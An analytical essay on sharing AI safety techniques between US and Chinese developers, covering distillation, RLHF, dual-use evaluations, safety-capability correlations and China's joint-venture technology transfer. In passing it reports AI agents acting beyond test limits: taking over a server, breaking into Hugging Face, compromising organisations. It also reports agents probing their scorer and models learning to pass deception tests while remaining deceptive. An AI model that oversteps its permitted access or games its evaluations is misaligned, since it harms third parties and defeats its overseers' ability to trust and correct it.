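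The argument for withholding is much weaker for other techniques. For example, a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen has little commercial or military use, and a rival that ran it might decide to hold back a dangerous model.

Withholding safety techniques also does harm at home. Publication reaches every recipient at once, so a government that wanted to keep a technique from Chinese developers would have to stop American companies from publishing it. That would end the part of the race to the top in which competitors adopt published techniques. Amodei would publish safety techniques but withhold chips and models. He separates what to share from what to withhold in almost the same way as the proposed law, but lets each company decide which techniques to publish.

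### Would developers use the time?

A national lead does not necessarily give individual companies time to be careful. OpenAI was ahead of every Chinese developer in July 2026 but resumed its hacking tests two days after finding that agents had taken over a server. Thorbecke argues that AI companies say they have to race because of China, but that the strongest pressure has come from one another. If that is right, American companies might race just as hard even with a longer lead over China.

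Under Amodei's plan, companies in democratic countries would try to deal with this by agreeing on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. In a ChinaTalk interview, he denied that supporting export controls conflicts with his worry about racing, because he was worried about the United States and China being evenly matched. But his later plan depends on American companies agreeing to slow down as well as on Chinese ones falling behind.

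There is a little evidence that a leading company will give up some of its lead. Amodei announced in November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Six weeks is a small part of an eight-month gap, though. The delay was also one company's choice, and competitors remain free to use it to catch up.

### Knowledge that leaks through distillation

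Withholding works only if rivals cannot get the same knowledge another way. American companies say that Chinese developers already get a good deal of it by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's output. A developer building a coding assistant might send a stronger model a huge number of programming problems, collect the solutions, and train its own model to produce similar ones. It would then have copied some of the stronger model's skill without access to its weights.

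Companies often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic objects to Chinese developers using thousands of fraudulent accounts to get round access limits and harvest answers from American models. It calls this "systematic industrial espionage" and says it gives those developers near-frontier capability at a fraction of the cost. It also wants Congress to clarify that the practice is illegal, which suggests that existing law is somewhat unclear.

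It is much harder to say how much of Chinese progress distillation explains. Anthropic cites an article in a state-owned Chinese outlet that called distillation the "back door" that the country's developers depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher who said that distillation saves developers from investing in their own data. Both are more persuasive than an American competitor's complaint, but neither measures the effect. Anthropic also credits Chinese developers' talent and access to American chips, and does not estimate how many months of progress each factor accounts for.

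AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that China has more than enough good engineers to build very powerful systems and mainly lacks computing power. If so, stopping distillation would slow Chinese developers less than Anthropic hopes.

Distillation is also a poor way to acquire safety techniques. Copying a model's answers does not copy a filter that runs alongside it as a separate program, or reveal how the company tested the model. Refusals can carry over, but a developer that wants coding skill has little reason to ask for bomb-making instructions and train on the refusal. CAISI's 2025 tests are consistent with this: a common jailbreak worked far more often on DeepSeek's models than on the American ones.

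If Anthropic is right about the scale of distillation, Chinese developers have been getting a lot of capability from American models but little of the safety work, which is the opposite of what the proposed law is meant to achieve. Supporters of sharing could reasonably say that since the capability has already leaked, the safety techniques should be shared too. Supporters of withholding would rather stop the distillation, since good safeguards would make the copied models easier to sell.

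### When the accident happens behind the frontier

A lead over a rival does not prevent the rival's accidents. In the summer of 2026, models from companies both at and behind the frontier acted outside the limits of their tests. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists incidents at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Moonshot. Anthropic's models compromised three organisations in July. Moonshot's incident involved Kimi K3, which trailed the best American models.

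Even the largest lead Anthropic hopes for would not solve this problem. Chinese developers who were 24 months behind in 2028 would have models roughly as capable as the American models of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A badly aligned model could therefore do that kind of damage without being the most capable in the world.

Supporters of a lead can answer that the world would be better defended by the time Chinese models catch up. After getting access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company released only to selected partners in April 2026, the team behind the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. After two years of such work, a Chinese model in 2028 would find fewer flaws to exploit than an equally capable American model would have found in 2026. This argument is good for software that people maintain but weaker for systems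 that nobody updates, such as the old machines some hospitals still run.

The US lead may not last either. AI Frontiers argues that Washington cannot indefinitely stop China from acquiring more computing power, so China will eventually have very powerful systems. Anthropic thinks the gap in computing power is widening, and cites an analysis in which the chips Huawei produces have 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Both could be right, since the gap could widen for years while China still gets enough chips to build dangerous systems.

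A state can therefore want a lead and still want its rivals to have some safety techniques. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has a security interest in AI safety with China, and that it can pursue this interest without trusting China, sharing frontier models or slowing down. The case for pursuing it is probably clearest for biological weapons. Defenders can patch a browser in days, but a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute, so it matters whether a Chinese model refuses to help make a pathogen, even if that model is two years behind American ones.

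## Can safety methods be separated from capabilities?

The proposed law assumes that developers can share safety techniques without sharing much capability. Safety techniques can also make models more capable, a side effect that researchers call a capability externality. Its size depends on the method. Sharing an incident report adds almost no capability, and sharing a misuse filter adds little. But a good method for training a model to do what people want can add so much that a competitor with no interest in safety would still want it.

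### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as its example of a capability externality. RLHF is the method that turned language models into assistants.

A language model starts by learning to predict the next word across a huge amount of text. It picks up a great deal of knowledge this way, but not the habit of answering. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may carry on with "What is the capital of Germany?", because its training text contains many lists of quiz questions. RLHF then works in three stages:

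1. People write good answers to thousands of requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each of many further requests, and people rank them. From the rankings, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a score.
3. The first model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and the training program adjusts the first model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The cycle repeats over thousands of requests.

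People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give each a mark, so the reward model learns from comparisons. If it gives one answer the score a and another the score b, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

With scores of 2 and 1, the probability is 73%. If people keep choosing the second answer, training lowers the first score and raises the second. In the third stage, the program tries to maximise

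score − β × log(p / q)

Here p is the probability that the model now gives the answer, q is the probability that it would have given that answer after the first stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the first-stage model. Without the penalty, the model tends to produce strange answers that the reward model scores too highly.

The method began as alignment work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) started from the problem that people can recognise many goals they cannot write down as a formula. A machine that pursues a badly written formula may do something nobody wanted. The team came mainly from OpenAI and DeepMind and included Dario Amodei. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the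 robot could do backflips.

Five years later, OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* that people preferred answers from a model trained this way with 1.3 billion weights to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Even for the largest model, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train the original GPT-3. OpenAI used a similar method to build ChatGPT later that year.

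Whether this was a gain in capability depends on the definition. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made the model slightly worse at some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translation. They called this an "alignment tax" and largely removed it by mixing in some of the original training. RLHF seems to have taught GPT-3 few new facts or skills, but it got the model to use what it already knew on request. A regulator who defined capability by scores on these tests would have classed RLHF as harmless to share, even though it soon helped to create the industry's most successful product.

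The third stage of RLHF also works without human judgements. A developer can replace the reward model with a program that checks answers to maths problems, and the same cycle then trains the model to solve them. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) found that capability gains increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. RLHF is one of these techniques, so a company that shared a well-tuned RLHF system would also be sharing much of a system for training capabilities.

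### Four risks in four areas

Bucknall and colleagues, who work at Western universities and research organisations, considered how risky it would be for rival countries to cooperate on safety research. They looked at four risks:

- The work might advance the global frontier of capability.
- It might help the rival catch up.
- It might expose other secrets, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure.
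- It might open a door to deliberate harm, for example if one side hid a backdoor in shared software.

They applied these to four areas: verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. Verification means checking claims about AI, such as how much computing power a training run used. Protocols are written best practices, including standards for reporting incidents. Infrastructure is shared software and computers for safety research.

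| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Opens a door to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

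Protocols are the safest to share because they mostly record what both sides already know. Verification is nearly as safe, since confirming the size of one training run doesn't help anyone improve the next one. But inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security, and a rival that helped write the verification software might build in a way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such software in the open and paying people who find flaws in it.

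Shared infrastructure is riskier because computers bought for safety experiments can also train other models, although joint use makes such training easier to notice. Evaluations can expose secrets because a good test of weapons knowledge requires specialists who have that knowledge.

These ratings are expert assessments, not results from an experiment or a count of past cases, and no numerical line separates "minimal" from "moderate". A Chinese panel might well be more worried about backdoors in American software. The ratings also cover broad areas of joint research, whereas a transfer requirement would apply to finished techniques.

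The four areas do not include alignment training or interpretability, so the ratings are most useful for techniques that developers would probably share with little resistance.

### Alignment training and interpretability

A developer that shares its alignment training could hand over several things, which transfer different amounts of capability. The written principles a model should follow transfer almost none, and Anthropic already publishes its own. The ranked answers used in training transfer more, because thousands of judgements about which piece of code is better will help train a model that codes better. A reward model puts those judgements into a form the recipient can use immediately.

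Sharing the training software, along with engineers to explain it, transfers the most capability. People who know how to keep a training run stable can use that skill for any goal. Much of this knowledge is tacit, so people have to pass it on by working together, as they did when nuclear rivals shared safety technology.

A developer can share part of its rankings when the behaviour they teach is narrow. For example, it could share only those that concern weapons, perhaps 10,000 dangerous requests, each with a good refusal and a bad answer. The recipient's model would learn to refuse such requests but would not get better at coding. The data would need careful handling, because the bad answers might contain real instructions and anyone who swapped the labels could train a model to help with weapons.

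A method that makes an agent reliable is much harder to share in part, because the developer cannot transfer the gain in safety without also transferring the gain in usefulness.

Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers inside a model represent and how the model uses them. A recipient of this research gets software for examining models and findings about particular ones, which it might use to check whether a model that gives polite answers is also planning to deceive its users. The steering vectors discussed earlier come from this kind of work.

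Most findings about how models work do not directly make them more capable, but they can help someone build a better model. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022), written mostly by Anthropic researchers, described small circuits that let a model spot a pattern earlier in a text and continue it. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) then used tasks based on that ability to find out why a type of model that needs less computation lagged behind the standard one, and introduced an improved version.

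A developer can share its interpretability software, or its findings about old or open-weight models, and withhold what it learns about its newest model. The small analog models that Upadhyay and colleagues propose would give outsiders more to examine, but sharing them would also share capability. If a developer shares only old findings, a recipient may have to redo much of the work, because a method for detecting deception in one model may miss it in another.

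### Tests that double as training signals

A dangerous-capability test consists of tasks, a way to grade them, and instructions for getting the model to do its best. A developer that receives the test learns whether its model is dangerous and can decide to hold it back or add safeguards. But the developer could also use the test to train the dangerous capability, because it supplies the tasks and scores needed for the third stage of RLHF, reinforcement learning.

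Some safety tests can also be used, unchanged, to train the skill they measure. Suppose a test contains 500 hacking exercises and a program that checks whether each attack worked. A developer finds that its model succeeds at 10% of them. It could report that result and stop, or it could have the model try each exercise 100 times and train it to behave more as it did in the successful attempts. After several rounds the model might succeed at 40%, and some of that skill would probably carry over to real networks.

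A test can also guide development even when nobody trains on it directly. A developer with ten versions of a model can test all ten and keep the one that is best at hacking. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a numerical test could guide someone who wants a dangerous capability. Instructions for getting the best results from a model are also sensitive. Asking a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their reasoning models.

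The risk of sharing a safety test depends on its subject. Few companies want a model that is good at making pathogens, so a biology test is mainly a worry if a state weapons programme obtains it. Hacking tests are harder to share safely because the skills they measure overlap with ordinary programming, which every developer wants to improve, and because governments want to be able to hack too. Tests for bias or false statements reveal very little sensitive information.

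Developers can share some parts of a test and withhold others. UK AISI has released Inspect, a software framework for running tests, which recipients can use without receiving any dangerous questions. A trusted body could also keep the questions and run the test itself, and early trials suggest that secure computing environments can keep test data private. Keeping the questions private also keeps the test accurate, because a model that has seen them in training will score too well.

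### Filters, oversight and incident reports

Filters against misuse are probably the easiest of the strong techniques to separate from capabilities. A filter can run beside almost any model, and it does not make that model better at maths. But it can make a powerful model fit to release, which helps the developer commercially even if the model can do nothing new.

The valuable part of a filter may be its ability to let harmless requests through. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that models better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A developer that had solved this problem would be reluctant to share its solution. It could share its definitions of forbidden content, or an older version of the filter, and keep the latest one. It could also run the filter as a service, but few companies would send their customers'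 conversations to a foreign competitor.

Filtering the training data reduces a model's capability, because the developer removes weapons-related material before training and the model never learns it. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from an open-weight model. Using the technique gives a recipient's model no new knowledge. But someone could also use the filtering program to collect dangerous documents, so a developer might prefer to share it only with recipients it trusts.

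Some safety techniques assume that a model may be working against its developer, so they limit what the model can reach and have people or other models check its actions. Bucknall and colleagues think that cooperation on evaluating these techniques avoids the main risks of testing models directly. The techniques help a recipient use a model it does not fully trust more safely, but they might also persuade it to use a model it would otherwise have kept switched off. Developers can share the general principles and keep the details of their own defences private.

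Incident reports transfer the least capability. A report describes what went wrong, how the developer noticed and what fixed it. It may still give a competitor a hint. For example, OpenAI's account of the attack on Hugging Face revealed that it had trained a research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, though not how. Reports are also easy to share in part, because the author can remove an unpatched software flaw or a detail of training and keep the lesson. Bucknall and colleagues want countries to agree on what counts as an incident and on who receives which details. A law could develop this idea into tiers of information.

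### Do safety scores only track capability?

In *Safetywashing* (July 2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to measure separability rather than argue about it. They asked whether the models that scored well on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) were simply the more capable ones. If so, a company could train a bigger model and advertise its higher safety score as safety progress, a practice they called safetywashing.

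They first built a capability score from 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They put the benchmarks on a common scale, then took the weighted sum of results that varied most across the models, known in statistics as the first principal component. Among 26 chat models, this score captured about 71% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks.

For each safety benchmark, they then compared the models' ranking with their ranking by capability, using Spearman's correlation:

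ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 (or 100%), and opposite rankings give −1. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation is hard to distinguish from another capability benchmark.

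Some of the results were as follows, with every score arranged so that higher means safer:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts (used in research on supervising advanced models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
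| Calibration error | Is as confident as its accuracy justifies | 20.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get around refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks correlated highly with capability. A benchmark's stated aim was a poor predictor of this correlation. For example, more capable models knew more about what is ethical but were worse at avoiding flattery. The weapons result is less surprising, since a model that knows more biology will usually know more dangerous biology.

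If a safety property is highly correlated with capabilities, a developer that is behind will get it in time without help, as its models become more capable. A sharing law therefore matters most for properties that do not improve as capabilities increase, such as resistance to jailbreaks. Ren and colleagues did not discuss this consequence.

### What a high correlation proves

An invented example shows how much these figures can tell a regulator. Five developers each have a model, and all five then adopt the same safety technique:

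| Model | Capability | Safety before | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| B | 35 | 42 | 57 |
| C | 50 | 48 | 63 |
| D | 65 | 61 | 76 |
| E | 80 | 70 | 85 |

Before the change, the two rankings are identical and the correlation is 1. A buyer who already has the capability scores therefore learns nothing more about the models' order from the safety benchmark. Model E's safety score of 70 is not proof that its developer did safety work, because training a bigger model might have been enough to reach it.

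The correlation does not prove that safety techniques raise capability. It would still be 1 if the technique was a filter that added 15 points to safety and nothing to capability, or a training method that added 15 points to both, because neither would change the rankings. A regulator who saw only the correlation could not tell the filter, which is fairly safe to share, from the training method, which is not.

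Suppose instead that only C's developer installs the filter. C's safety score rises to 63, overtaking D's, which stays at 61. The correlation between safety and capability falls only to 0.9, even though the filter improved safety without adding capability. To find out whether a technique also adds capability, someone has to test a model's safety and capability before and after applying it.

Five models is also a very small sample. If two benchmarks were unrelated, 5 of the 120 possible orders of the models would give a correlation of 0.9 or more, so a researcher who tried 24 unrelated benchmarks could expect to find one such result by chance.

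Readers raised related objections under the study's accompanying summary, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*. One pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety work, so the two could rise together without either causing the other. If developers began removing weapons knowledge from their best models, the strong negative correlation could reverse. Someone could also lower a correlation by choosing which models to include. One of the study's authors agreed that the figures do not show an intrinsic or causal connection, but defended them as a starting point for identifying which problems will remain as models grow.

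Another reader asked whether the slope mattered more than the correlation. A safety score that rises only from 50 to 51 as models grow can correlate perfectly with capability, but no company would advertise a one-point gain. A targeted safety technique might then add 20 points, a clearly larger improvement.

Later studies support part of the original finding. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which they kept for their main analysis. Scores on several kinds of safety benchmark, including those for ethics and bias, correlated more strongly with capability scores than with one another. One widely used bias test includes a question about who is strong, given only that a man and a woman go to the gym together. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model may miss it through poor reasoning as easily as through prejudice. Refusal tests were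 an exception and seemed to measure something separate from capability.

Results for agents are less settled. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of models. On one of the benchmarks, scores on a general knowledge test correlated at 0.71 with how well models told safe behaviour from unsafe, but at only 0.16 with how often they recognised safe behaviour as safe. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of eight agents that operate phones, found a correlation of only 0.24 between general capability and safety.

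Wang and colleagues also found that models from different developers differed in safety even when they scored similarly on knowledge tests. This suggests that developers' choices affect safety separately from how much their models know, which is encouraging for a sharing law. But the knowledge tests may have missed differences in the models' skill as agents, and the study included only a few models from each developer.

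### Evidence too useful to publish

In 2026, a dispute over whether safety work can be separated from capabilities arose from a risk assessment rather than a safety technique. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data so that METR could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

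Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said the purpose was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a list of important evidence that it could or could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

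The evidence in this case was about how to do AI research faster, so a large overlap with capabilities is not surprising. A report on how often a filter misses bomb-making requests would reveal much less about capabilities. Anthropic chose the redactions and benefits from withholding information from competitors, and outsiders cannot check whether every redaction was necessary.

The arrangement still shows one way to share part of an assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A competitor or regulator that trusts METR can use these conclusions without seeing the evidence. A Chinese developer that wanted to repeat the assessment on its own models would learn much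 less.

### AI agents as alignment researchers

AI agents can now do some alignment research. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) notes that developers already use AI systems to automate major parts of their safety and oversight work. In 2026, agents reduced alignment failures in small open models.

A company could share a method that makes a small model less sycophantic and give away little else. The automated alignment researchers that find such methods are much harder to share safely. They have to come up with ideas, test them and build on what works, and they would need much the same skills to improve a model's programming ability. A law that required a developer to share these agents would probably require it to share one of its most valuable tools for building better models.

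Automated research may also reduce the need to share methods. Agents can work most easily on a failure that someone has already defined and found a way to measure. A recipient with capable agents of its own might therefore need only a good test for deception, and could let the agents search for a fix. The main danger of sharing tests is that recipients can use them as a training signal, but here that would be an advantage, because the signal would train models for honesty instead of hacking.

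It is unclear whether this would work on frontier models, which may fail in ways that small models do not. Training against a test can also teach a model to pass it without becoming more honest. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for clues about their scorer. A recipient that relied on a single shared test for deception might end up with a model that had learned to pass the test while remaining deceptive.

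## What forced technology transfer spread in Chinese industry

A law that carefully separates safety techniques from capabilities could still fail, because the people who pass on one kind of knowledge also have the other. China's policy towards foreign manufacturers is a large and well-studied example of a government making companies share technology. For decades, many foreign companies could produce in China only through a joint venture, a firm co-owned with a Chinese partner. Economists call the policy "quid pro quo" because foreign companies provided technology in return for access to the Chinese market.

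### Technology in exchange for a market

China opened to foreign investment in 1979 but allowed it only through joint ventures until 1986, according to Choi, Cui and colleagues (2025) in *The Dynamics of Technology Transfer*. Chinese carmakers learned little from the first joint ventures. *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2024) explains that foreign carmakers used these ventures to avoid import tariffs of around 250%. They mostly shipped kits of parts to China, where the ventures' workers assembled the cars.

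In 1994, the Chinese government tightened the terms by banning assembly from kits, requiring the ventures to set up research centres and use local parts, and limiting foreign companies to half of each venture. The Chinese partners were state-owned companies, so the government had much control over the ventures' main decisions. The ownership limit for cars lasted until 2022.

Foreign companies contributed designs, licences and know-how. General Motors brought the designs for Cadillacs and Buicks, according to *International Joint Ventures and Internal Technology Transfer vs. External Technology Spillovers* (Jiang, Keller and colleagues, 2018). In 2007, the American company Symantec, then the world's largest developer of security software, agreed to contribute software licences to a venture with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. The venture ended in 2012, largely because Symantec worried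 that its ties to Huawei would hurt its standing with the US government. An American AI company that shared a safeguard with a Chinese developer might have the same worry, though under a transfer requirement it could point out that the US government had required it to share.

### Did China force companies to share?

When China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001, it accepted rules that barred it from demanding technology in exchange for market access. It also dropped the joint venture requirement for many activities, though not for making cars. Many investors avoided joint ventures once they could. Joint ventures' share of foreign direct investment in China fell from 63% in 1997 to about 21% in 2012, while the share of wholly foreign-owned firms rose from 36% to 77%.

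The US government argued that the pressure to share had continued informally. In 2017, the US Trade Representative opened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to retaliate against unfair trade practices. The office reported in 2018 that Chinese partners might ask for or require technology before completing a deal. It conceded, in a passage that Choi and colleagues quote, that Chinese law might not explicitly require this, but called it "often an unwritten rule for market access". The Trump administration used the findings to justify tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese imports.

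The Chinese government denied forcing foreign companies to transfer technology, arguing that they had signed their contracts voluntarily and profited from them. Choi and Shin (2025), in *Did US Multinationals Transfer Too Much Technology to China?*, repeat a saying among executives that "voluntary is the new mandatory". China's Foreign Investment Law, passed in March 2019 and in force since January 2020, forbids officials to use administrative means to force companies to transfer technology, but such a ban is hard to enforce against an unwritten rule.

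In a survey by the American Chamber of Commerce in China, which Bai and colleagues cite, 21% of 434 companies reported pressure to transfer technology. The share was higher in aerospace (44%) and chemicals (41%).

Both governments were partly right. A carmaker could refuse the terms by staying out of China, and the ones that signed expected to make money. But the Chinese government allowed no other way to build cars there, so that foreign companies would bring their technology to a Chinese partner.

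### What the Chinese partners gained

Jiang and colleagues measured how far the technology spread by combining records of Chinese manufacturers from 1998 to 2007 with a register of joint ventures and patent data. This let them separately study the ventures, the Chinese partners, and firms with no stake in a venture.

The ventures did well, as one would expect of firms that received foreign technology directly. They were about 30% more productive than other Chinese firms with similar characteristics, according to a summary of earlier estimates by Jiang, Keller and colleagues (2019), in *China’s Joint Venture Policy and the International Transfer of Technology*. (A firm's productivity is how much it produces from given amounts of labour, equipment and materials.)

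The gains to partners are harder to measure. Foreign companies chose partners that were already larger, more productive and more innovative than other Chinese firms, so simply comparing the two groups would exaggerate the benefit. Jiang and colleagues instead compared changes over time. If a partner's productivity rises by 20% after it forms a venture, while that of firms that never form one rises by 12% over the same years, the estimated effect of the venture is the difference, 8 percentage points.

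By this method, forming a venture raised the partner's productivity by 7.3% and its patent applications by about 5%. The productivity estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 14%. A second method, which allows the effect to differ between firms and years, gave 15%. The partners had not been pulling ahead of other firms before their ventures began, which makes it more likely that the ventures caused the gains. Small, young and private partners seem to have gained the most.

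Choi and colleagues found something similar when they matched 176 Chinese firms that formed their first joint venture with comparable firms that never formed one. Four years later, sales at the joint-venture firms had risen 27% relative to the others. Their patents had also moved closer to the technical fields in which their foreign partners held patents.

Neither study proves that knowledge caused the improvement. Jiang and colleagues calculated productivity from revenue, so a partner that could charge higher prices would look more productive even if it had learned nothing. Sales might also rise because a venture brought in money or contacts. The change in the partners' patents is better evidence of learning, since money alone would not shift a firm's research towards its foreign partner's specialities.

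### Learning a partner's strengths

Bai and colleagues designed a sharper test for the car industry, asking whether Chinese carmakers became good at the same things as their foreign partners. For example, BMW's venture with the Chinese company Brilliance made cars with strong engines, and Toyota's venture with First Auto Works (FAW) made fuel-efficient ones. If the Chinese companies learned from these ventures, Brilliance's own cars should have relatively strong engines, and FAW's own cars should be relatively fuel-efficient.

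The data came from surveys of new car owners that the research company J.D. Power ran every year from 2001 to 2014. Owners answered more than 200 questions about defects, from a parking brake that would not hold to a broken cup holder, and rated over 100 features of their cars.

A good venture might simply have chosen a good partner, so Bai and colleagues removed each model's overall quality from its scores. An invented example shows how this works:

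| Car | Engine | Interior | Average | Engine relative to average | Interior relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made by the venture | 8 | 6 | 7 | +1 | −1 |
| Made by the Chinese partner alone | 5 | 3 | 4 | +1 | −1 |

The partner's car is worse in both respects but has the same relative strength. Bai and colleagues also adjusted for what was typical of each type of car in each year, so a sport utility vehicle did not score higher just because it had a more powerful engine than a small saloon.

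They then compared nearly 14,000 pairs of models, each made up of one venture's model and one that a Chinese company made on its own. When a venture's model was one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) better on some aspect of quality, its partner's own models of the same type were 0.098 standard deviations better on that aspect than other Chinese companies' models. This resemblance is modest, about 17% as strong as the resemblance between two models of the same type from a single venture.

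To estimate how much ownership ties had improved the partners' cars, Bai and colleagues applied this figure to the gap in overall quality. The partners' own cars had 498 defects per 100 cars in 2001, and the ventures' cars averaged 179 over the whole period:

(498 − 179) × 0.098 ≈ 31 fewer defects

The partners' cars had 375 fewer defects per 100 in 2014 than in 2001. Ownership ties therefore explain 31 of those 375, or 8.3% of the improvement.

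Chinese carmakers without a foreign partner also cut their defects, from 348 per 100 cars in 2001–2003 to 133 in 2014. The 8.3% figure excludes anything foreign companies did for the whole industry, such as raising the standard of local parts suppliers, so it probably understates their total influence. Without the policy, foreign carmakers might also have brought better technology to factories they fully owned, and the figure can't account for that.

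Bai and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the resemblance. It appeared only for ventures formed before 2000, when most Chinese companies had too little experience making passenger cars for anyone to have matched partners by their strengths. Few buyers saw the ventures' cars and the partners' cars as close substitutes, so the companies were probably not copying each other to please the same customers. The resemblance was strongest in partnerships more than ten years old, which fits slow learning better than a one-off handover of designs.

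### Workers, suppliers and the factory floor

Very little of this knowledge moved through formal deals. Bai and colleagues found 10,626 patent sales and licences involving Chinese car firms between 2001 and 2019, and only 27 came from a joint venture. Formal deals were more common in industry as a whole. In *How do Multinationals Impact China's Technology?*, Ma and Zhang (2024) calculate that joint ventures that filed patents from 2000 to 2015 eventually sold about 12% of them to domestic firms.

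Workers seem to have carried much more. Bai and colleagues collected the job histories of about 53,000 people in the car industry from the Chinese version of LinkedIn. Of those who left a joint venture for a Chinese carmaker, 27% went to the venture's own partner, compared with the 9% expected if people moved at random. Bai and colleagues estimate that these moves account for about 34% of what partners learned through ownership ties. An engineer who has spent five years fixing gearboxes at a Volkswagen venture can use that experience in the next job without taking any documents.

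Shared suppliers account for a further 14%. A venture's model and its partner's model shared 12 suppliers on average, compared with 5.4 for models from unconnected companies. A supplier that learns to make a better brake for the venture can sell the same brake to the partner.

Partners also seem to have learned by watching the ventures at work. A partner's cars resembled the venture's more closely as the venture built more cars, while the partner's own production experience made no clear difference. The resemblance was strongest when the partner built its cars in the same province as the venture, but it was still substantial when the factories were far apart, so partners could evidently carry what they had learned to their own plants.

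These shares are rough because LinkedIn covers only some workers, and companies that already cooperate closely may exchange staff for reasons that have little to do with learning. About half of the effect remains unexplained.

### Firms that had signed nothing

Knowledge also reached Chinese firms outside the joint ventures. Jiang and colleagues found that from 1998 to 2001, each extra percentage point of an industry's sales that came from joint ventures was associated with 0.9% higher productivity among the industry's other Chinese firms. From 2002, the figure was about 1.5%. Suppliers to the ventures also gained in the later period, perhaps because the ventures taught them to meet higher standards. Firms that bought from the ventures did not gain.

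Choi and colleagues found a similar spread in patents. After a foreign company formed a joint venture, Chinese firms that were not its partners cited its patents more often.

Technology therefore spread beyond what the companies had agreed to transfer. A foreign company had good reason to equip a venture whose profits it shared, but little reason to strengthen a partner that might later compete with it. The partner learned anyway, and so did the partner's competitors. This learning was not necessarily theft, since an engineer who changes jobs or talks about work over dinner often breaks no law. None of these studies separates lawful learning from the use of stolen designs.

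Outside firms gained more after China eased its rules, and Jiang and colleagues suggest this was because foreign companies brought better technology once WTO membership had made Chinese policy more predictable. That is plausible but hard to prove, because so much else changed in China at the same time. They found that neither tariff cuts nor the privatisation of state companies explained the increase. But the increase did not come mainly from the industries where China had relaxed its investment rules the most, so easing the joint venture requirement may have mattered little.

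Their earlier summary compared joint ventures with wholly foreign-owned firms and found that other firms learned about equally from both. China might therefore have gained much of the benefit without requiring foreign firms to take a partner.

### Did American companies share too much?

A company that forms a joint venture considers its own profits, including what it may lose when its partner becomes a competitor, but it has no reason to consider what other companies at home will lose. Suppose an American manufacturer expects a venture to bring it $100 million after its own future losses, and stronger Chinese competition will cost other American firms $150 million. The manufacturer will sign, and American companies as a group will be $50 million worse off.

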